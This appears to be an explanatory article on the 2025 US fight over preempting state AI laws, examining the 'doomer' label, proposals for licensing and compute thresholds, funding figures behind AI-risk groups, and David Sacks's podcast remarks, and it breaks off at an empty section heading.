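# "Doomer" framing in the 2025 campaign to preempt state AI laws

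## What was the 2025 fight over state AI laws about?

In 2025 the Trump administration, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and much of the technology industry tried to stop US states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Congress had passed no general law on AI, and state legislatures had started writing their own. Republicans in Congress first put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into that summer's budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt in the autumn, through the annual defense bill, also failed. On December 11 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

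Several people in this campaign, especially the White House adviser David Sacks, blamed the state laws on "doomers", by which they meant a rich and organized network of people who think AI could destroy humanity. They also made arguments about cost, competition with China and political bias.

### How federal law overrides state law

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. In implied preemption, the statute has no such provision, but a court infers that it overrides state law because a state rule conflicts with it or because Congress evidently meant federal law alone to govern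 the field.

Congress has preempted state laws many times. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating an airline's rates, routes or services. The moratorium was more unusual because it would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal one. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that this made it especially dangerous. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, classify it as ordinary express preemption and note that in 1998 Congress stopped states from taxing internet access without creating a federal tax instead. That precedent is real but much narrower, since it banned one kind of tax rather than rules for a whole technology.

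A president alone cannot preempt state laws. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that Trump's December order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Trump could tell officials to sue states, withhold grants and start work on federal rules that might later preempt state laws. The lawsuits must be based on the Constitution or existing federal law. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the order gives the Justice Department no new legal powers.

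That is why the campaign began in Congress and chose the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes most bills need. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, Adam Thierer defended the later turn to the White House by saying that Congress was too dysfunctional to do its job.

### The state laws

State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Many state AI laws are narrow. Nearly every state has outlawed nonconsensual AI-made sexual images of real people, and more than half ban deceptive AI-made campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. The Brennan Center found important AI laws in at least 40 states, including both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled ones.

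Four broader measures matter most for the national argument. Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). High-risk systems are those that weigh heavily in consequential decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. The act never took effect because the state replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

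The other three concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and the large-scale harm they might do.

- California's SB 1047 would have required developers of powerful models to test them for safety before release, as The Hill reported. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, adds that it would have made developers liable in some circumstances for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks; Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.
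- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later to the day, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and protects whistleblowers. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), also lists a new channel for reporting serious safety incidents to the state.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, imposes duties of transparency, safety planning and incident reporting on developers of large frontier models, in the summary by Eden, a lawyer who gives January 1, 2027 as its expected starting date. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

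### The people and organizations

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's "AI and crypto czar", the adviser in charge of policy on both. Ted Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and led the push for the moratorium in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, co-sponsored a shorter, five-year version with Cruz and then turned against it.

Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm with investments in AI, argued against state AI laws on constitutional grounds. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington where Thierer works, also supported preemption. Unlike much of the AI industry, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53.

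Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is the largest funder of work on AI risk and has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that urges donors to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. Some effective altruists prioritize preventing catastrophes, including runaway AI.

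Support for the moratorium did not split neatly along party lines. Polis, a Democrat who had signed the Colorado act, supported it, while seventeen Republican governors wrote a letter against it. In December, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies called Trump's order "a huge lost opportunity" for a populist movement (WBHM, *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*).

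### Where the word "doomer" comes from

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. By 2008, members of internet forums about peak oil, the point at which the world would begin to run short of oil, used it for people who expected society to collapse as a result. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon character, a man in his twenties who had given up. The following year, the word spread into arguments about climate pessimism.

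The term "doomer" became familiar in debates about AI around 2023. Followers of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, used "doomers" and "decels" (for "decelerationists") as insults for people who urged caution. Some people in Berkeley's AI safety circles also used "doomer", without malice, as shorthand for a set of views about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

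People called "doomers" have never all held the same view. Many think human extinction from AI is plausible enough to be worth some sacrifice to prevent, a position that heads of leading AI companies have also endorsed. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it is highly probable. Hardly anyone believes that disaster is certain and effort pointless, which is what the word suggests in ordinary English.

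In AI, "doomer" first referred to a fairly small group. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an excerpt from an MIT Technology Review article, is still about that group, the researchers and policy experts who warn of existential risk and mostly prefer to call themselves advocates of AI safety. The article distinguishes them from the "AI ethics" camp, whose members also want regulation but often dismiss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any task, as science fiction that distracts from present harms.

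Sacks and others stretched the meaning of "doomer" in more than one way. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", treating a warning about danger as a prediction of when it would arrive. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who gives such warnings, replied in effect that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

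Sacks went further in November, when he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks drew on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion of funding to a handful of donors, Open Philanthropy by far the largest. He also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll shows a gap in opinion but not what caused it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits.

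In January 2026, Fortune (2026) defined the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. That definition also covers critics who dismiss the idea that AI will cause human extinction but expect it to wreck the job market.

### The arguments for preemption

The patchwork argument was that differing state laws would make compliance too costly. Frazier and Thierer asked readers to imagine New York passing the RAISE Act while Illinois passed a similar bill, each with its own reporting rules and outside audits. They granted that two such laws "may not seem too onerous" but worried about how the costs add up. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, answered that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have long coped with state rules, and that AI companies already comply with heavier ones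 in Europe. Alvarez added that large technology firms had opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a single standard.

Supporters of preemption said the burden of complying with state laws would fall hardest on small firms, which cannot afford a legal department for every state. Alvarez conceded that this concern "may not be baseless" but thought large companies would gain at least as much from preemption. The concern applies more to Colorado's act, which covered businesses that merely use AI, than to SB 53, which requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

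Another argument for preemption was competition with China. Trump's order, as quoted by the law firm Covington, called for American companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the race for AI supremacy. This is an argument for light regulation rather than uniform regulation, since a strict national law would slow companies down too. It supports preemption only if Congress replaces the state laws with lighter rules, and the order did ask for a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

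Critics said Colorado's law would produce "woke AI" because its duty to prevent discriminatory outcomes would push developers to bend a model's answers toward progressive ideas of fairness. The order likewise objected to state laws that embed "ideological bias" in models. According to Sanders and Schneier, Vice President J.D. Vance wanted preemption so that "progressive" states would not control AI's future.

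In September 2025, Andreessen Horowitz added the legal argument that some state AI laws burden trade between states so heavily that they violate the Constitution's commerce clause, even without a new act of Congress. Bullock thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive such challenges unless they deliberately favor in-state businesses over out-of-state ones, and the AI laws in dispute do not.

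Unlike the other arguments, which concerned what the laws would do, the doomer charge concerned who wanted them and why. People who made it quoted the most drastic proposals from people worried about AI, pointed to who funded those people, and called moderate laws extreme by association, often all at once. Each of these points needs its own evidence, and none of that evidence bears on whether 50 sets of rules cost too much. Adelstein replied to the point about funders that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

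### Timeline, May to December 2025

- May 8: At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Cruz asked witnesses whether they might support a moratorium on state AI laws.
- May 14: The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium as part of the budget bill.
- May 22: The House passed the bill.
- June: Cruz revised the Senate's version several times. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act.
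- July 1: The Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which criticized states with "burdensome" AI rules.
- September: Cruz released a legislative framework for AI that revived the idea of preemption. On September 29 Newsom signed SB 53.
- Early November: Sacks posted about the "Doomer Industrial Complex".
- November 17–18: News broke that House Republican leaders were considering preemption for the defense bill, and Trump backed the idea on Truth Social the next day.
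- November 20: DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) gives this date for the leak of a draft executive order, which the White House then apparently paused.
- Early December: Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) identifies this as what prompted the administration to act without Congress. On December 8 Trump announced that an order was coming.
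- December 11: Trump signed the order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".
- December 19: Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting the country's de facto safety rules for frontier AI companies.

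## Which drastic proposals did opponents of regulation point to?

Opponents of AI regulation could quote written proposals that people worried about existential risk made between March 2023 and October 2024. The proposals were to license AI developers, ban the release of some open models, imprison people who broke the rules and halt work on superintelligence for 20 years. No legislature enacted any of them.

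Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose work Sacks later drew on, collected about a dozen drastic proposals in *2024: AI Panic Flooded the Zone*, which the technology blog Techdirt published in December 2024. She usually quoted actual statements, but several of her summaries are broader or harsher than the proposals.

Many of the proposals depend on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Each step up in the exponent is a tenfold increase, so a limit of 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times higher than one of 10^23.

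### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the oldest and most extreme of these texts in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, had just proposed a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky answered in TIME that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. He gave no number for the ceiling.

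Weiss-Blatt quoted Yudkowsky's demand to shut down the large clusters of chips that train AI models and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". She quoted his words accurately but left out the text between them, which shows that he was writing about a country outside an international agreement that was building such a cluster. He was describing how states would enforce a treaty, not the powers of an American regulator, though he accepted that enforcement might lead to war.

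Eliezer Yudkowsky has not withdrawn his proposal for military strikes to stop AI development. According to *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), he and Nate Soares proposed in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments bomb laboratories suspected of developing AI. As in his earlier proposal, the book places such strikes within an international treaty.

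### The limit that would have caught Llama 2

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit best known for its one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Techdirt, CAIS proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP some time before Gladstone AI's plan of February 2024. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer cannot recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Weiss-Blatt objected that the ban would have covered Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023.

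Simple arithmetic can test her objection. A common estimate of training compute multiplies a model's parameters (the adjustable values it learns) by the tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and then by six. The six stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to correct the model afterwards. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens:

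70 billion × 2 trillion × 6 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is more than eight times the limit. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, comes to 8.4 × 10^22 and would have slipped just under it. Weiss-Blatt was therefore right about the larger versions of Llama 2 but not about all of them. The same estimate, applied to figures that developers have published, gives these results for other models:

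| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | July 2023 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33 |
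| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both Chinese, use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. Every model in the table except GPT-3 is open. The proposed ban would have kept open models below the level OpenAI reached in 2020, and by 2025 it would have ruled out every leading open model.

In December 2025 Weiss-Blatt wrote that developers had trained "tens" of models with more than 10^25 FLOP. The makers of the leading models of 2026 have mostly not published their training compute, but the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some idea of the scale. That threshold is a thousand times the CAIS limit.

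People have been able to download Llama 2 since 2023 without any catastrophe, which is strong evidence against the 10^23 limit but much weaker evidence against limits set near the frontier. Techdirt quoted the investor Krishnan Rohit's complaint that the danger line is "always just a bit higher than where we are today".

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) argued for setting compute thresholds low. Because algorithms improve, the reader reasoned, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Regulators are unlikely ever to lower a threshold, so they would have to start with one that looks absurdly strict, perhaps strict enough to exclude GPT-4. Another reader replied that a legal limit would give researchers a reason to get more out of less compute, and FLOP would then stop being a good measure of danger. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a law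 firm's analysis, similarly warns that efficient training may make such thresholds irrelevant to regulators' goals. DeepSeek-V3, for example, performed about as well as the largest version of Llama 3.1 but needed less than a tenth of the compute.

CAIS's own position changed considerably. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, worked with State Senator Scott Wiener on California's SB 1047, which covered models starting at 10^26 FLOP of training compute and did not ban open models.

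### Gladstone AI's action plan

Gladstone AI, a small American company, wrote *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) for the State Department under a $250,000 federal contract, according to Techdirt. The plan, finished on February 26, 2024, compares the risks of advanced AI to those of weapons of mass destruction. According to a notice on its first page, the views are its authors' and not the government's.

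Under the plan, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers and control the supply chain for AI chips within one to three years. Later, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to make rules and to license the development and deployment of AI. Congress would also establish criminal and civil liability and define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. The plan also includes an international treaty regime with an agency to monitor compliance.

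To choose a threshold, they asked how long a rival would need to train a leading model from scratch. For example, they described rules under which matching GPT-4 would take 18 months even on the worst assumptions. They expected regulators to choose their own numbers and change them as the technology developed.

Weiss-Blatt quoted the plan as treating models as "dangerous until proven safe" and suggesting "jail time" for people who released them. The executive summary contains neither phrase and mentions criminal liability without naming a punishment. But TIME's news article on the full 284-page plan reported that publishing the inner workings of powerful models might lead to jail. The quotation about jail is therefore fair, but her introduction is less so, because she presented the plan as an attempt to ban existing AI models.

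Gladstone had addressed that reading months earlier. Replying to Mowshowitz, who thought the thresholds too aggressive, the company wrote that all the numbers in the plan were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". TIME had described one example as a level just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which would not have restricted either model. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but correctly warned that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway.

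Gladstone has not withdrawn the plan. In announcing a later policy guide for Congress, Gladstone AI presented the guide as a continuation of it.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, turned similar ideas into a complete bill. In its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), posted on March 11, the group wrote that its bill corresponded to the part of Gladstone's plan on licensing and liability. The proposed agencies also had almost the same name. Critics who listed the two proposals as separate examples were to some extent counting one idea twice.

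The most detailed public reading of the bill is *RTFB*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favors regulating advanced AI. The bill sorted AI systems by how much concern they raised. Developers who used less than 10^24 FLOP in a final training run would initially have had no obligations. Above that, developers would have had to register their training plans and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of a set of benchmarks for dangerous abilities, they would have had to stop training and apply for permits.

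Permits were the core of the bill. The developer of a "high-concern" system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the finished model and its deployment, and would have to apply again after any substantial change. Three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days. Developers of narrow tools, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

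Under the proposal, anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions or defied an emergency order could have gone to prison for 10 to 25 years. Training without ever applying for a permit would have been only a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in jail, and Mowshowitz pointed out that this gave people a reason not to apply. Victims could have sued developers without proving negligence. The president could have declared an AI emergency for up to a year and used it to suspend permits, seize models or stop frontier development altogether.

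Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz supported most of its aims but worried that the agency could take an applicant's reputation into account, which might let a government refuse a permit to Elon Musk or shut out newcomers. He also thought the 10^24 FLOP threshold was too low.

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt quoted CAIP's goal as a "strict licensing regime" that would "clamp down on open-source models" and make developers liable under civil and criminal law. That wording does not appear in the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), which announced the bill on April 9, although the release does list permits, both kinds of liability and emergency powers. The bill was vaguer about open models. It required officials to weigh the benefits of openness against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model,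 and it ruled out automatic decisions. Mowshowitz still thought that no open high-concern model could meet the bill's criteria, so "clamp down" describes the likely effect well enough. The bill also exempted existing systems, which Weiss-Blatt did not mention.

By the time the moratorium reached Congress, CAIP had replaced this bill. The new version, released on April 29, 2025, relied on private auditors and exempted every developer that spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A federal office would still have reviewed the audits and issued deployment permits. The new version also kept the emergency powers but added compensation for innocent parties. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, called the rewrite "more Republican-friendly" and said CAIP was not advocating a pause, though he wanted the government to be able to impose one.

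CAIP closed in 2025 for lack of money. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former employee blamed both hasty hiring and donors who set too high a bar for advocacy groups.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires permits of this kind. Licensing came up again when *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described the White House's June 2026 action on an Anthropic model as a de facto licensing regime.

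### A Narrow Path

ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), published "A Narrow Path" in October 2024. In it, the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, and three co-authors proposed that governments prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years and use the time to build institutions that could control it.

Weiss-Blatt wrote that *A Narrow Path* called for a 20-year pause instead of the six months that others had asked for. The number is right, but the comparison suggests a halt to AI development in general. The paper proposed the 20-year pause only for superintelligence, with licensing and other strict limits for developers of less capable systems. In 2026 Weiss-Blatt also called the plan Connor Leahy's. Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and has worked with ControlAI, was not one of the paper's authors.

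ControlAI has kept its main demand. In a later brief for American policymakers, it asked them to require a license for training above 10^25 FLOP and to ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 the group had begun paying online creators to spread its message.

### How the list reached the campaign

Techdirt's list also included smaller proposals. The International Center for Future Generations wanted to ban the open release of advanced models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted to ban developing anything above the level of GPT-3. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, had called for the government to stop the release of Llama 2. Weiss-Blatt later acknowledged that Ladish had changed his position.

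She introduced most of these as attempts to "ban currently existing AI models". That is accurate for the Campaign for AI Safety and, at the time, for CAIS. It is doubtful for Gladstone and wrong for the Future of Life Institute, whose entry in her list describes strict regulation of fewer than ten systems. Most of her quotations are sound, but her introduction would lead readers to believe that a whole movement had wanted to outlaw the chatbots people were already using.

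Before Weiss-Blatt's list appeared, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* had made a similar argument against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, describing a movement with "hundreds of millions of dollars behind it" that had pushed to pause AI research. Weiss-Blatt supplied the details, and in another article, "The AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", she mapped the funders and the groups they paid for. The All-In podcast, co-hosted by David Sacks, showed that article on screen in May 2025.

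### Where the $1.6 billion came from

Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that the effective altruism movement had put $1.6 billion into groups concerned with existential risk from AI. In an earlier Techdirt article, *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, she had used public grant databases to estimate the total since 2014 at half a billion dollars.

Two corrections account for most of the rise. In a post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* preserves, she noted that two existing totals, of $500 million and $883 million, left out $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute. In an endnote to the December 2024 article, she also raised her figure for Open Philanthropy's grants from $735 million to about $780 million. She did not set out the full sum, but these numbers reproduce it if the $883 million already contained the older Open Philanthropy figure:

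$883 million + $665 million + $45 million = $1,593 million

About 42% of the total therefore comes from a single gift. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, which it turned into $665 million. This is money one organization received, not a movement's spending on lobbying. Buterin is also not among the three main donors Weiss-Blatt named, who are Dustin Moskovitz, investor Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

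The Open Philanthropy figure is broad too. It combines grants for AI risk with two wider categories of work on global catastrophes, and Weiss-Blatt treated all three as synonyms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the grant-maker's funding for AI safety research at $336 million, less than half as much. AlgorithmWatch had no reason to understate the number, since it argues that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing.

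Much of the money paid for things other than campaigning for laws. Weiss-Blatt's own examples include $7.5 million for Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel on YouTube. The former CAIP employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy, although anyone raising money for advocacy has an interest in a low figure. Weiss-Blatt was right that a few donors paid for a large share of the field, even on the narrowest count.

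The size of the funding does not show that donors directed the proposals. Fortune noted that Weiss-Blatt's map contained hundreds of entities, from university laboratories to blogs. Some of the harshest ideas came from people with little money. CAIP had received grants from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, yet it could not raise enough to stay open. Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, once proposed life imprisonment for exceeding a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a demand it has since deleted. Weiss-Blatt herself described the group as a loose set of volunteers outside the network that the billionaires fund.

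## What did David Sacks say about "doomers" while the moratorium was in Congress?

The All-In Podcast released *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel* (2025) on May 31, nine days after the House passed the moratorium. Sacks was working for the White House but still co-hosted the show with the investors Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Friedberg. The four spent about the first 24 minutes of the episode on a segment listed as "The AI Doomer Ecosystem".

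Sacks argued that Anthropic and others exaggerated AI's dangers, and that one donor funded most of the groups repeating the warnings. He said those groups, President Joe Biden's former AI staff and Anthropic formed a single network that sought worldwide control over computing power. He thought the government power this would require was more dangerous than AI itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz soon wrote a long rebuttal. He worked from YouTube's automatic transcript, which mostly does not identify the speakers, and some of his replies miss what Sacks said.

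### The charge of hype

Calacanis opened with a recent warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%. Sacks said there were legitimate worries about AI but that nobody could know that "50% of white collar jobs are gonna be lost within two years". He thought such forecasts were meant to grab headlines.

Amodei's forecast was milder than that. He had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor. Mowshowitz also found the forecast too aggressive, but was confident that Amodei believed it.

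Sacks's other example was bioweapons. He said Anthropic had publicized an output from its Claude model that a bioterrorist could supposedly use, and that the alarm helped bring about the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. He said the output was later "discredited", but not by whom or how. Sacks was talking only about that output, and he added that AI might one day help someone make a bioweapon, but Mowshowitz took him to be dismissing all the concerns raised at the summit.

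Palihapitiya suggested a financial motive, saying that Anthropic's safety warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising. He gave no dates and told listeners they could check with a chatbot. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had closed its latest funding round before Amodei gave his warning about jobs, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had lately played down existential risk in public.

Sacks did not go as far as Palihapitiya. He thought the people at Anthropic "believe it all the time", even if they timed their press releases to suit investors. He said he was more interested in the politics and was not attacking the company or its products. By October he was accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Axios' *New AI battle*, 2025).

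### One funder and many groups

Calacanis then put Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of AI risk groups on screen, along with her total of $1.6 billion, and accused effective altruists of astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a popular movement. Sacks read out her main points, which were that the groups had similar names and logos, the same people and the "same funding source". He said the source was Open Philanthropy and called the groups "almost different fronts" for one ideology.

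The $1.6 billion does not support the claim about a single source, because much of it was Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute.

Mowshowitz called the charge of astroturfing a lie. He wrote that surveys showed Americans really were worried about AI, and that venture capitalists and technology companies spent far more on lobbying than the people who feared catastrophe. He gave no figures for the spending, and the surveys cannot settle the matter, because people may sincerely hold a worry they picked up from a funded campaign.

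Sacks left out better evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of Horizon, a program that placed AI specialists in government. Fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz later chaired. A donor that pays the salaries of people advising on AI rules has real influence over policy. But Horizon was hardly a front, since it listed the placements on its own website.

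### The network

Sacks described a "very tightly wound network" that joined effective altruism, the Biden administration and Anthropic through family and employment ties.

The family link was Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy's grant-making and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Sacks spoke as if Karnofsky still gave out its grants, but Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January (Fortune, 2025), so his tie to the company was closer than Sacks described.

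The employment link was that Anthropic now employed two former Biden officials: Tarun Chhabra, whom Sacks called probably the most powerful Biden official on AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the government's AI Safety Institute. Albergotti confirmed both hires and said that Ben Buchanan, another Biden official, advised the company. He also named two Anthropic policy staff who had worked for Republicans, Benjamin Merkel and Mary Croghan. Mowshowitz thought the company was simply hiring talented people who had become available.

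Anthropic hired these officials after they left government, so their new jobs do not show that the company directed Biden's policy while they were in office. At most, the hires suggest that the officials and the company already thought alike.

Sacks also called the people behind the network "committed leftists" and "Trump haters". His evidence was that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had funded Chesa Boudin, a progressive San Francisco prosecutor whom voters recalled. He also cited Reed Hastings of Netflix, who had just joined Anthropic's board and had once tried to force Peter Thiel off Facebook's board for supporting Trump. He concluded that they believed in "empowering government to the maximum extent". Those episodes concern party politics and don't show how much power any of them wanted the government to have over AI.

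### "Global compute governance"

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips used to train and run it. Governments can count chips and control their sale much more easily than they can control software. Sacks told listeners that "a quick search" would show that the network wanted control over access to chips, safety regulation, international agreements, and ethical and social requirements.

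Sacks said this sounded like Biden's policies. Biden had signed a long executive order on AI and created the AI Safety Institute. His administration had also promoted international summits and written the "diffusion rule", which restricted sales of American AI chips to much of the world.

Biden's policies partly resembled the agenda Sacks described. Albergotti, who was not defending Anthropic, wrote that the AI safety movement had influenced Biden's orders. But the policies were weaker than that agenda or different in kind. Biden's order required companies to inform the government when they trained models above a certain size, but not to ask permission. Under the diffusion rule, the United States alone decided who could buy American chips, which heavily restricted trade but gave no power to an international body.

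Sacks could have found stronger support in the proposals that Weiss-Blatt had collected, such as Gladstone AI's plan for an international treaty. No one on the show quoted them or mentioned a licensing bill or a compute threshold. The hosts talked about funders, a marriage, former jobs and a general aim, so listeners could not judge how drastic the proposals were or which groups had made them.

### Government control as the greater danger

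Sacks said the greatest dystopian risk from AI was probably that the government would use it "to control all of us", and that this was the only such risk for which he had seen "tangible evidence".

He cited "woke AI" as evidence. In 2024 Google's image generator had produced pictures of a Black George Washington, and Sacks said that Biden's executive order had tried to build diversity policies into AI models. According to him, the administration also planned to pick two or three large companies as winners, and in return they would fill their models with progressive values. He said that only Trump's election had stopped this.

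The Google images were real, but Sacks gave no evidence connecting them to the network. Mowshowitz replied that Google had made that mistake on its own and that effective altruists and Anthropic did not care about diversity policies. He traced the story about chosen winners to Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and considered it at best a gross misunderstanding of something a Biden official had said. Sacks has not dropped the story; MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative outlet, reported in March that he had replied "True" to a 2024 video of Andreessen accusing the Biden administration of trying to centralize AI.

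The moratorium fight does not fit well with the claim that safety regulation was a way to protect a few large companies. If it was, OpenAI and Google should have been among those that gained, yet both pushed for the moratorium while Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. This does not refute the claim, since a large company could want strict federal rules and no state ones, but it makes Anthropic an odd example of an industry giant using regulation to protect itself.

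### What Sacks conceded

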